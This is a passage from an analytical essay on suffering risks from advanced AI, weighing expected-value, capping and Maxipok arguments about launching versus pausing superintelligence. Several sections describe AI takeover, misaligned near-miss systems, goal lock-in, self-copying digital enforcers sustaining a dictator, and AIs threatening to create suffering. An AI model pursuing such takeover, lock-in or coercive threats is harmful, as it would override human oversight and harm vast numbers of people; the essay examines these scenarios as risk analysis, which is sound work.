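Giving priority to suffering doesn't require unlimited badness either, but it can lead to a different kind of fanaticism. DiGiovanni describes views that give some forms of suffering lexical priority, meaning an act that adds no such suffering is always better than one that does. Someone who applied this to risks would refuse to launch superintelligence because of a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single day of torment. Capping badness wouldn't prevent this, because on this view no amount of happiness can make up for the suffering.

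Unknown risks can bring open-ended badness into arguments about suffering risks. Baumann thinks the s-risks listed so far may be only a small fraction of the total, and Tomasik finds it plausible that something totally unexpected will dominate future suffering. They may be right, but nobody can point to a mechanism that limits the size or probability of an unknown risk, so an advocate can give it whatever numbers the conclusion requires.

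### How much suffering lies in the worst futures

Baumann examined the worst-case focus more closely in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021). He borrows the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. Here it is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if a few futures contain nearly all of it. He suggests 0.75 as a rough mark above which extreme outcomes dominate. (Global income scores between 0.61 and 0.68.)

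He thinks it plausible that future suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. It would then follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail on the bad side. If σ, the parameter that sets the spread, is 2, about one future in six is more than seven times as bad as the median.

| σ | Gini coefficient | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures | Share in the worst 5% |
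|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 75% | 91% |

The expected total is finite in every row. Far enough out on a log-normal curve, outcomes ten times worse are less than a tenth as likely, which is the condition for the total across the bands in the launch example to settle at a finite value. So a small share of futures could contain most of the expected suffering without an open-ended tail.

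Deaths in wars seem to follow a different curve, the Pareto distribution, on which the chances fall by the same factor at each tenfold step, as they do in the bands. If each step is a twentieth as likely as the last, the Gini coefficient is about 0.62, similar to that of global income. It reaches 0.75 at about a fifteenth and 1 at a tenth, where the expected total becomes infinite. Extreme futures can therefore dominate a finite expected total, but only within a narrow range of these factors.

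Baumann doesn't claim to know which curve is right. He looks at how people treat other dangers and finds only moderate support for concentrating on the worst. Police forces spend a significant share of their resources, but not all, on the worst crimes. Hardly anyone prepares for an earthquake that kills half the population. He recommends devoting a significant fraction of resources, but not all, to worst cases.

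He also sets aside much of the open-ended tail. Uncertainty about the size of the universe, or about whether we live in a simulation, would make the distribution of suffering very unequal, but he doubts that this is what people deciding how to act should care about. He prefers to compare how much suffering we should expect from each of the states that civilization might settle into. He isn't convinced that these expectations span more than about six orders of magnitude. In the launch example, six tenfold steps reach only the seventh band.

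DiGiovanni's version of the argument requires that a fairly small set of factors account for a large fraction of expected suffering. One candidate is an AI that locks in its goals and keeps the world in the same state for a very long time. If a cruel regime of this kind had a 1% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about one in 23,000, and its chance of lasting 10,000 would be practically zero. But nobody knows how stable such a regime would be. If its yearly chance of ending is equally likely to be one in 100, one in 10,000 or one in a million, it has a 45% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 12% chance of lasting a million. Its average lifetime is about 337,000 years, and 99% of that comes from the most stable of the three possibilities. The critic has a point here, because the heavy tail comes from ignorance about stability.

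Even a heavy tail wouldn't justify concentrating on one or two vivid scenarios. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* compares the worst futures to the most common words in English. In one large sample of American text, 135 distinct words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, made up half the text. The worst 1% of futures might be equally varied.

### Are s-risks too likely to ignore?

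The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* replies more directly to the charge. It accepts that ignoring tiny probabilities is a plausible way to avoid Pascal's mugging, but argues that s-risks as a class are too likely to ignore because astronomical suffering could arise in many independent ways, the mechanisms are familiar, technology keeps adding new ones, and future populations could be enormous.

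Ruling out digital minds would still leave oppressive governments and factory farming as pathways to large-scale suffering, but the pathways may share many of the same preconditions. Nearly all require a technological civilization to survive, and many require its most powerful members to care little about the victims. Suppose there are ten pathways, each with a 1% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 9.6%. If all ten depend on a single condition that has a 2% chance, and each has a 50% chance once that condition is met, the chance that at least one happens is only about 2%.

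However the pathways are related, their combined chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Ten pathways can raise the probability at most tenfold, and it would take a million pathways at one in a trillion to reach one in a million. (This matters only to people who ignore risks below some threshold. For expected value, the suffering from different pathways simply adds up, whether or not they are connected.)

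Shared causes also have an advantage, since one project might block many pathways at once. DiGiovanni's argument depends on something like this. Advocates therefore face a trade-off, because more independence between pathways makes it more likely that at least one will happen but reduces what any single project can do about it.

The point about familiar mechanisms is strong. People have caused vast suffering through cruelty and even more through indifference, so we don't need exotic theories to expect more of it. The evidence on scale is weaker. According to DiGiovanni, the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. This is a terrible increase, but it is less than tenfold, and Baumann says factory farming doesn't qualify as an s-risk for this reason.

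Technology could increase or reduce suffering. The twentieth century's weapons caused suffering that earlier generations couldn't have imagined, but cultured meat might end factory farming, and engineers might design digital minds that are happy. This is a reason to expect a wider range of futures (a larger σ in the table above), but not necessarily a worse typical one.

Population size is the reason most open to the critic's charge, because a larger population makes a disaster worse without making it more likely. But a larger population does make any fixed amount of suffering easier to exceed. If the future contained a million times as many beings as today and one in a thousand suffered terribly, the victims would outnumber everyone alive now by a thousand to one. That would be an s-risk by most definitions, but the other 99.9% might have wonderful lives, and many people would prefer such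 a future to extinction.

### Published estimates

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, makes the same distinction in its guide *S-risks*. It thinks the future will very likely contain at least some suffering, potentially far more than has ever existed on Earth, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction have a very low probability, much lower than that of extinction. It gives no figure and writes, "We don't know how likely s-risks are." Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, a talk for newcomers to the subject, argued instead that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI.

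No one seems to have published a numerical estimate of the chance that AI will cause an s-risk, let alone of the chances of torments of different lengths. The closest figure may be Tomasik's estimate of about a 70% chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. But this is a personal judgment about total suffering, which would also increase in a mostly happy future that was much larger than the present.

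Estimates for digital minds are easier to find. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports an early 2025 survey of 67 researchers and forecasters. The median answers were a 90% chance that a computer could in principle have subjective experience, a 20% chance that someone will have created a computer with subjective experience by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

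A larger survey covered 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), their median estimates of the chance of AI with subjective experience by 2034 were between 25% and 30%. Caviola and Saad's own dates don't look far from the survey's, since they report that both groups also put the chance at 50% by 2050.

These are all opinions, and experts can agree and still be wrong. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes an early attempt to estimate a probability from evidence, using several views of consciousness. The model strongly favors consciousness in chickens and very strongly favors it in humans. It doesn't favor consciousness in language models to the same degree, although some evidence supports it under some of the views.

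A conscious computer need not suffer. Caviola and Saad asked about the total welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one, and the median answer was slightly positive. A fifth of those who answered expected it to be negative, for instance because companies might neglect welfare or training might be painful. Because this is a share of respondents and would include anyone who expected even a slightly negative total, it isn't a 20% probability of an s-risk.

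If the surveys are roughly right, doubt about whether programs can suffer roughly halves the chance of AI torment. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how many digital minds would suffer, how badly and for how long, and there is very little evidence on these questions.

### The chance of making a difference

Even a one-in-1,000 chance can look like a Pascal's mugging to some people. Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that it is a mistake to see any risk of one in a million or more this way, because people routinely and sensibly guard against such risks. Engine failure causes a fatal airline crash on fewer than one flight in a million, but pilots still practice for it. The chance that a planet-killing asteroid will hit Earth this century is about one in a million to one in 10 million, and most people are glad that astronomers look for such asteroids.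 Lewis leaves open whether probabilities as small as $10^{-60}$ should be treated differently.

One of Lewis's readers thinks the quality of the evidence matters more than the size of the probability. On this view, if good astronomical models showed that a tracking program had a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction, we should take the figure at face value, but we shouldn't do the same for a guess that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis agrees that poor evidence matters, but would lower the estimate to allow for it and then use the result normally. Estimates for s-risks are poorly supported.

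The essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes a similar case about extinction. People who work on AI safety usually put the chance of extinction in the next decade at 10%, 20% or 50%, and the essay's own estimate is about 1%. These are ordinary probabilities, like the chance that a person has red hair. A reader who works in AI safety replies that the risk might be substantial but a typical person's influence on it is vanishingly small.

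An extreme case that people have discussed online shows the difference. In it, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell, and a stranger offers to fix the result in return for your wallet. Hell has a 50% chance, but paying would still be foolish because the decision should depend on the chance that paying changes the result, and the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

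The government in the launch example can remove the whole risk by not launching, so if the chance of torment is one in a million, its chance of making a difference is also one in a million. A researcher's chance of making a difference is smaller than the risk itself. 80,000 Hours thinks that fewer than 50 people work explicitly on s-risks. If the chance of an AI s-risk is one in 1,000 and 50 people can together reduce it by a tenth, each of them has on average a one-in-500,000 chance of preventing it, which is above Lewis's line. If the risk were one in a million, each person's chance would be one in 500 million.

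The difference could also be negative. DiGiovanni doubts that general work on AI alignment reliably reduces s-risks, since it could turn some complete failures into near misses and give cruel people a tool that obeys them. Another of Lewis's readers would ignore any argument that supports an action and its opposite equally well, as in the case of the opposite muggers. The argument for research on AI designs that make near misses less likely would pass this test, because we can explain how the research would help.

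### A capping test

To check whether an argument depends on the tail, one can cap suffering at a modest level, count every worse outcome as only that bad, and compare the proposal with its best rival, then gradually raise the cap and compare them again. The argument doesn't need the tail if the proposal wins while the cap is still at a level that precedent or a well-understood mechanism supports, but it does if the proposal wins only at much higher caps. Unlike adopting a bounded disutility function, using this test doesn't require believing that badness has a limit.

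Suppose a foundation is choosing among three projects. The first is certain to spare people a million years of severe illness. The second funds safeguards against the mistreatment of digital minds. There is a 50% chance that digital minds will exist by 2050, a 10% chance that they will suffer in large numbers if they do exist, and a one-in-500 chance that the safeguards would prevent that suffering, so the overall chance of making a difference is one in 10,000. The 50% comes from a survey, but the other two numbers are invented. The third project tries to prevent an AI from tormenting minds for as long as physics allows, and has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of making a difference. The table shows the expected years of suffering that each project prevents.

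| Cap, in years of suffering | Equivalent to a billion minds suffering for | Safeguards | Project against the longest torments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{9}$ | 1 year | 100,000 | 32 seconds |
| $10^{10}$ | 10 years | 1 million | 5 minutes |
| $10^{12}$ | 1,000 years | 100 million | 9 hours |
| $10^{18}$ | 1 billion years | $10^{14}$ | 1,000 |
| $10^{21}$ | 1 trillion years | $10^{17}$ | 1 million |

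The safeguards match the rival at a cap of ten billion years of suffering and beat it at any higher cap. Caviola and Saad's median respondent expected digital minds to have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. A decade of mistreatment on that scale would reach the cap. It would require no new physics and could result from indifference like that behind factory farming, so the safeguards pass. If the guesses were a hundred times too optimistic, the cap would have to rise to a trillion years, or ten billion minds for a century, which is harder to support but not absurd.

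The project against the longest torments fails because it matches its rival only if the cap is at least $10^{21}$ years, and we can't estimate from what we know about AI how likely a torment that long is.

Whether the argument for refusing to launch superintelligence survives a cap on years of torment per person depends on how likely torment is. Suppose the risk of death is 10% and one year of torment outweighs a thousand good years. If the chance of torment is 1%, refusing is better once the cap reaches about 120 years of torment, which a cruel ruler with advanced medicine might be able to inflict. If the chance is one in a trillion, refusing is better only when the cap is above 1.2 trillion years.

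The test doesn't show where the evidence runs out, and people will disagree about that. An advocate can also pass the test by exaggerating the probability instead of the badness. But people can at least investigate a claim that digital minds have a 10% chance of being mistreated, by studying how companies treat AI systems or what laws protect them.

### Extinction and vast future populations

Arguments for preventing extinction often use large numbers too. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that the expected number of future sentient beings is vast. They compare the benefits of influencing the far future with those of distributing malaria bed nets, which they use as a rough upper limit on the near-term good the same money could do.

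Here the test caps the number of life-years that extinction would destroy. The lowest sensible cap counts only the eight billion people alive now, who have about 320 billion years left in total. Under this cap, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 saves 32 million expected life-years. If a year of life counts the same as a year without illness, that is far more than the million years of illness the foundation would prevent, and the project would still do more good if it lowered the risk by any amount above one in 320,000.

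Projects that reduce the risk by less can match the rival only if future people count. A project that lowers the risk by one in a billion needs a cap of $10^{15}$ life-years, which is a population of ten billion for 100,000 years. That is much longer than recorded history, though some species have lasted longer. Lewis mentions the more extreme claim that a $10^{-20}$ chance of $10^{40}$ is as good as a certain $10^{20}$. An argument that relies on that claim fails for the same reason as the project against the longest torments.

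Preventing extinction therefore tends to pass at a lower cap than preventing s-risks, partly because everyone alive would be a victim and partly because people have at least tried to estimate the probability. But someone who relies on a huge future population to argue for preventing extinction can't consistently dismiss s-risk arguments for using huge numbers. Some effective altruists expect future happiness to outweigh suffering by a million to one, according to Althaus and Gloor, who consider this far too optimistic. Even at that ratio, a future with $10^{16}$ years of happy life would contain the equivalent of ten billion years of suffering, the level at which the safeguards matched their rival.

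A cap can also distort the choice between projects. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the principle, which it credits to Bostrom, that reducing existential risk should be the only priority for people who care equally about all times. That focus would make sense if every likely future were either extremely good or comparatively worthless. A low limit on value could divide futures this way, because any decent future would come close to the limit and survival would be nearly all that mattered. Forethought finds this justification inadequate. Similarly, a foundation that used a low cap on badness to choose its projects, and not just to check an argument, would see no value in shortening a torment if even the shorter torment exceeded the cap.

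## Which way do the worst outcomes point if both building and pausing AI risk them?

In the launch example so far, a government could remove every risk of torment by never launching superintelligence. This understates the risk of refusing. Bostrom describes the real choice as one "between different risky trajectories", since a world without superintelligence keeps its present dangers and will probably face new ones from other technologies. If torment is among those dangers, the argument for refusing might also support launching.

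Pausing here means any attempt to stop people from building superintelligence, for ten years or for good. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. The bill had not become law by early December. By then, OpenAI's leaders had proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

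### How building could lead to torment

The usual worry about misaligned AI is that it kills everyone. One forum commenter pictures the superintelligences people might build as a landscape, where height represents how good the outcome would be. Most of it is a flat plain of systems that would simply kill everyone. A tall peak represents systems that want what people want. The pit around it is far deeper than the peak is high, and represents systems that almost want what people want, the near misses that DiGiovanni describes. The commenter would rather land on the plain than aim for the peak and more likely end up in the pit.

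The commenter thinks the pit is so deep because pain is easier to produce than everything people value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, agrees that it is much easier to cause a human terrible pain than rapturous joy, but attributes this to evolution. An animal can lose its whole reproductive future by dying within minutes, and nothing could improve that future as much in so short a time. Engineered minds need not have this history, so their best experiences might be as good as their worst are bad. This argument weakens the claim that the pit is so deep, but not the claim that a design that nearly succeeds could land there. Nobody has measured how likely that is.

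Misuse requires an AI that obeys and a person who wants something terrible. Forethought expects a few future actors to try to make things as bad as possible, though far fewer than try to make them as good as possible. AI could also keep such a person in power. Digital enforcers can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and reload the originals to check that their goals haven't changed. A dictator who was secure for only ten years could use those years to find ways of staying in power for another twenty, and develop advanced AI within that time.

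But someone who wants power doesn't necessarily want to torment people. One participant in the debate over Bostrom's paper imagines a self-appointed god-emperor ruling a luxurious utopia where everyone has been brainwashed into gratitude, and thinks this would still be much better than today's world of death and disease. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, made a related point in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written debate on an effective altruism forum. John gives s-risks low priority because our descendants will probably choose to put only a very small share of their energy into suffering. John is less sure about the extremes, where maximal pleasure sounds "meh" and maximal suffering sounds awful. Even a very small share of a galaxy's energy could also sustain a great deal of suffering.

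### How pausing could lead to torment

Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". For example, careful developers might stop while careless ones carry on. Those who stopped would lose their lead and the chance to build defences against a dangerous system that somebody else finished. A pause also gives more groups time to catch up, so several rival superintelligences might appear at about the same time. Conflict between AIs that threaten to create suffering is one of the standard ways an s-risk could arise.

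Advocates of a moratorium answer that this describes a bad pause. If the superpowers took part, they say, research on superintelligence would carry the stigma that eugenics carries now, and the few people who persisted would be easy to stop. That seems right about eugenics, which offers a government little strategic advantage, but it is less convincing about AI. The number of people able to persist may also grow. One online commenter calculates that a three-week training run would take three years with 1/52 of the computing power, or more likely one year if the researchers first spent some months improving efficiency.

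If the hardware gets cheaper, a ban has to reach further, which raises the worry about coercion. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration against advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Enforcing the restriction on research would require governments to monitor what scientists work on and publish. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how AI could go badly wrong, opposes broad restrictions for a similar reason. It argues that a future controlled by a few unelected people would be bad even if everyone were well off, and it would limit restrictions to specific, measurable risks.

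The best objection to the worry that a pause would lead to global oppression is that governments have largely controlled nuclear weapons without forming a world government. Restricting chips need not lead to control of everyone either. An oppressive regime would also fall far short of a torment outcome, unless the enforcers kept their emergency powers long enough to build the forbidden AI themselves, as a dictator whose rule was initially limited to ten years might.

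Pausing might also prolong suffering that better technology would have ended. Bostrom counts the present suffering of people and animals among the drawbacks of going without superintelligence. A permanent ban could leave wild animals suffering as they do now for as long as the Earth supports complex life, which MacAskill, in the symposium, put at about a billion years. The objection is that technology can spread suffering as easily as end it. Greg Colbourn, a donor and campaigner for a global moratorium, argued in the same debate that a moratorium would leave time to make sure nobody takes factory farming into space.

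These routes differ a lot in how bad they could get. No animal on a paused Earth could suffer for ten billion years, because it would die long before then, and eventually the planet would be gone too. Suffering that long would require something like the technology the pause forbids, so pausing could lead to it only if the pause fails, ends badly, or leaves the enforcers with the technology. Someone certain that a ban would hold forever could therefore reasonably say that only building risks the longest suffering. But hardly anyone is entitled to that certainty, and with stakes this large, even a small chance of failure is enough to make the longest suffering count against pausing too.

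### The launch example with torment on both sides

Let $h_L$ be the chance of torment if people launch superintelligence and $h_P$ the chance if they pause. Leaving out terms worth less than a hundredth of a year, launching has the higher expected value if

$$1{,}400 \times (1 - x) - 40 \;>\; (h_L - h_P) \times w \times T.$$

The left side is the ordinary advantage of launching, in years of life per person, and the right side is the extra expected torment. Only the difference between the chances of torment with and without launching matters, so someone who thinks torment is likely either way and someone who thinks it is almost impossible can reach the same conclusion.

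Suppose, as before, that the risk of death $x$ is 10% and that a year of torment cancels one good year. Suppose also that the torment lasts ten billion years. The ordinary advantage of launching is 1,220 years. If the chance of torment is two in a million with launching and one in a million with pausing, launching adds 10,000 years of expected torment, which outweighs that advantage, so the government should pause. If the two chances are swapped, pausing adds the 10,000 years, and the government should launch.

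The argument can also lead a cautious government to act recklessly. Suppose the risk of death is 98%, a little above Bostrom's threshold. Launching then gives 28 expected years of life and pausing gives 40, so without torment the government should pause. But if the chance of torment is one in a million higher with pausing than with launching, and the torment would last more than about 12 million years, the government should launch despite the 98% chance of killing everyone.

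The table applies four rules to these cases. "Building riskier" means that launching carries a two-in-a-million chance of torment and pausing a one-in-a-million chance, and "pausing riskier" means the reverse. The torment lasts ten billion years in every case.

| Rule | 10% risk of death, building riskier | 10% risk of death, pausing riskier | 98% risk of death, building riskier | 98% risk of death, pausing riskier | What drives the verdict |
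|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value without a limit | Pause | Launch | Pause | Launch | Which side has the higher chance of torment |
| Maximin | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie | The same torment is possible either way |
| Bounded disutility, with $B$ at a million life-years | Launch | Launch | Pause | Pause | Risk of death and length of ordinary life |
| Ignoring chances below one in 100,000 | Launch | Launch | Pause | Pause | Risk of death and length of ordinary life |

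Under expected value, the row would look the same if the risk of death were zero. Under maximin, the tie depends on both torments having the same maximum length. If they had no maximum, there would be no worst outcome to compare. If the longest torment possible under a pause were one day shorter, maximin would favour pausing, however much more likely that torment was. The usual tie-breaker, which compares the next-worst outcomes, also favours pausing, because launching can kill everyone and pausing leaves 40 years of life.

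The last two rows give the same result for different reasons. With a limit of a million life-years, the one-in-a-million difference still counts, but only for about one life-year, too little to overcome a lead of 1,220 years or even 12. When the risk of death is 98%, pausing loses its advantage if its chance of leading to torment is more than about 12 in a million higher than building's. A higher limit $B$ would lower that threshold.

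Ignoring small chances removes both torments from the comparison, but near its threshold this rule can exaggerate the difference between two risky options. Suppose the chance of torment is 11 in a million with launching and nine in a million with pausing, and the threshold lies between them. The rule counts the first chance in full and the second as zero, so launching appears to add 110,000 years of expected torment instead of 20,000.

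Every torment figure in the table is invented, so these verdicts are no guide to whether governments should pause AI. The example shows how sensitive the verdicts are to those figures. Under unlimited expected value, a difference of one in a million in the risk of torment, which no one knows how to estimate, outweighs a difference of 88 percentage points in the risk of killing everyone.

### Are the two kinds of worst case equally urgent?

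Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, argues that it isn't accurate, even as a first approximation, to treat human control of AI as the good outcome and loss of control as the bad one, as people debating a pause often do. Vinding, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks it unclear whether futures under human control carry a lower risk of astronomical suffering (s-risk) than futures under AI control, because people have moral failings and would keep competing with each other. Tomasik, for instance, puts only a 52% probability on human-controlled advanced AI leading to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. Vinding considers it roughly as morally urgent to avoid the worst cases of one kind as of the other. He isn't against campaigning for a pause, but he doubts that a realistic one would clearly help and expects other work on s-risks to do more good.

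The symposium discussed this question in March 2025. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, had argued that preventing extinction saves billions of existing people, but that the welfare of their descendants should come first because far more of them could have good or bad lives. Colbourn answered that a global moratorium would serve both aims by protecting people now and reducing the s-risks from superintelligence. The reply in the thread cited Vinding and raised the danger that a pause would let more groups catch up.

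Colbourn then objected that Vinding had not justified his claim of equal urgency. He argued that superintelligence would be much more powerful than humanity and could probably cause suffering on a much larger scale, which is a strong reason to prevent it. This is a good point if the alternative is a world without superintelligence. But Vinding's human-controlled futures include those in which people control superintelligent machines. Those machines would be just as powerful, so the two kinds of future would differ in what the controller wants. Colbourn and Vinding are partly comparing different things, and they might agree that if a moratorium held, it would avoid the largest disasters of both kinds.

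Colbourn's other views are also hard to reconcile with a large s-risk from AI. He puts the chance that misaligned superintelligence will wipe out the biosphere this century at about 90% without a well-enforced moratorium, and expects the AI that takes over not to be conscious. If he is right on both counts, nothing would be left on Earth to suffer. MacAskill, by contrast, was at least 80% confident that there would be many conscious AIs if AI took over, and those AIs could be victims. Colbourn could reply that even a small chance of victims on that scale is enough, but his argument would then depend on an unlikely, extreme outcome.

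### Maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome

A government might try to avoid these comparisons by asking only which option is more likely to avoid disaster. Bostrom's principle about existential risk, known as Maxipok, is a rule of thumb of this kind. It tells people to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In the launch example, Maxipok would favour a temporary pause in every column of the table, because launching has a 10% or 98% chance of killing everyone and the difference in torment is negligible beside that. The length of the torment makes no difference, so the rule isn't fanatical. (A permanent ban is less clear, since it might itself count as an existential catastrophe.)

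MacAskill and Assadi think the Maxipok rule can recommend harmful actions. In their example, terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. Maxipok recommends the world government, even though the future would be worth 95% of its full value with it and 99% on average without it.

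The example is about bioweapons, but it fits a coercive pause on AI quite well. It also shows when such a pause would be worthwhile. If the risk of extinction were 10%, as in the launch example, the same government would raise the expected value from 90% to 95%. The dispute is then about ordinary quantities, such as how dangerous AI is and how oppressive the enforcement would be, which people can at least argue about with evidence.

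On a forum page for *Against Maxipok*, a commenter objects that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would leave the world less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so count as existential catastrophes. Maxipok already implies avoiding those. This is a fair defence of Maxipok for the worst regimes, but not for the one in the example, which reduces value by only 5%.

MacAskill and Assadi's other objection is about the bad end of the scale. They imagine a future in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating suffering. A decision-maker who expects this future can gamble on a technology that will either end civilization painlessly or make the hell ten times as large. They find it fairly plausible that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, in which case the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the larger hell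 is below 10%. (Their text mistakenly gives the 10% as the chance of the painless end.) They argue that however bad a hell is, a much larger one could be twice as bad, so there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be.

Anyone who agrees with them and also puts a low limit on goodness may have to conclude that extinction is better than either building or pausing. About $10^{22}$ star systems are within reach. If a happy civilization in one system is already close to the best possible future, then a chance of more than one in $10^{22}$ that someone would turn all the systems into hells makes human survival bad on average. MacAskill and Assadi present this as a problem for the view about value, and nobody in the debate recommends acting on it.

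In his reply to Bostrom, Haggstrom finds the restriction to existing people uncharacteristic, since much of Bostrom's earlier work was about the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He calls it a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under attack. Bostrom can publish calculations that favour an early launch, and when critics object, he can say that they merely follow from one perspective. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first, since the one from an impersonal perspective may never appear. Bostrom did tell readers that he had set the impersonal analysis aside and might never do it, and that other important factors would affect the best timing.

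Haggstrom wants majority consent before any launch. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he might find "a bit much". With a majority vote, nobody needs to estimate the chance of a ten-billion-year torment, but the vote would also raise the question of who consents to a pause. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and a young and healthy majority could vote to make them wait.

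### Does ignorance cancel the two sides?

A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, complains that nobody knows whether stopping AI or pressing on would reduce the risk, and that this makes most of the other discussion meaningless. One natural response is to treat torment as equally likely on both sides, so that it cancels out, and to decide based on everything else. The launch example would then reduce to Bostrom's original calculation.

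It is as hard to justify treating the two risks as exactly equally likely here as it was for the opposite muggers. There are specific reasons to worry about near misses and different specific reasons to worry about a runaway enforcement regime, and they give us no grounds to think the two are exactly as likely.

A small change to one of the two chances can test whether a person really believes they are equal. Suppose a new clause in the treaty lowers the chance of torment under a pause by one in a million. If the chances had been equal, pausing would now mean 10,000 fewer years of expected torment per person than building, which would settle the question in favour of pausing. Hardly anyone who was undecided would feel that the clause settled it. Their state of mind is closer to having no settled comparison than to believing the chances are equal.

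The two risks don't cancel for someone who is almost evenly divided, either. Suppose someone is 52% confident that launching has a higher chance of torment than pausing, by one in a million (Tomasik's figure for a different comparison), and 48% confident of the reverse. On average, launching is then riskier by four in 100 million. With a 10% risk of death, this makes pausing better once the torment lasts more than about 30 billion years. As with the opposite muggers, near-cancellation only means that the torment must last longer to reverse the choice.

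Ambiguity aversion, the attitude that Buchak considered, lets the risks of torment from building and pausing cancel in some cases. If all anyone knows is that each risk lies between zero and 1,000 in a million, a pessimist uses 1,000 in a million for both, and the torments don't affect the choice. But if research lowered the top of the range for pausing to 999 in a million, that change alone would make the pessimist switch to pausing.

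Another possibility is to accept that the difference between the tails has no definite value and could have either sign. Expected value then favours pausing on some reasonable estimates and launching on others, so it can't settle the choice. The ordinary advantage of 1,220 years can't settle it either, and nor can the treaty clause, because both are small compared with the range of possible torment. Anyone who wants the ordinary considerations to decide must also set aside effects that nobody can estimate, as Rethink Priorities recommends for some very improbable outcomes. I would justify this by saying that the difference is too poorly known to guide a choice, which is a weaker and more defensible claim than that it is zero.

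### What evidence could break the tie

Evidence helps with this comparison only if it changes the difference in risk between building and pausing. Proof that computer programs can suffer would make torment more likely whether people built superintelligence now or lost control of a pause later, so it might barely change the comparison. Research on near misses is more useful because it bears mainly on the risk of building soon. Experimenters could measure how often training that almost succeeds produces an AI that pursues the opposite of what its designers wanted. To assess the risk of pausing, historians could study how often governments give up emergency powers and how well past bans held against countries that refused to join. Engineers could work out whether inspectors can enforce a limit by counting chips, or whether falling hardware needs would soon force them to monitor people.

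The longer the torment, the more precise the evidence must be. With a 10% risk of death, and if each year of torment cancels one good year, the difference in chances has to reach $1{,}220/T$ before it affects the decision, where $T$ is the length of the torment in years. That is about 12 percentage points for 10,000 years of torment, 0.12 points for a million years, and one in 8 million for ten billion years. Studies of treaties and training failures might reveal a difference of several percentage points, but even larger studies of the same kind would not come close to revealing one in 8 million.

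The case for some work doesn't depend on whether building or pausing AI risks worse outcomes. In the symposium, MacAskill distinguished between making human-controlled futures more likely, making them better, and making AI-controlled futures better. Legal protection for digital minds could reduce the worst outcomes under human control, and training AI systems never to use suffering as a threat could reduce them under AI control. A government could fund both before deciding whether to support a pause.
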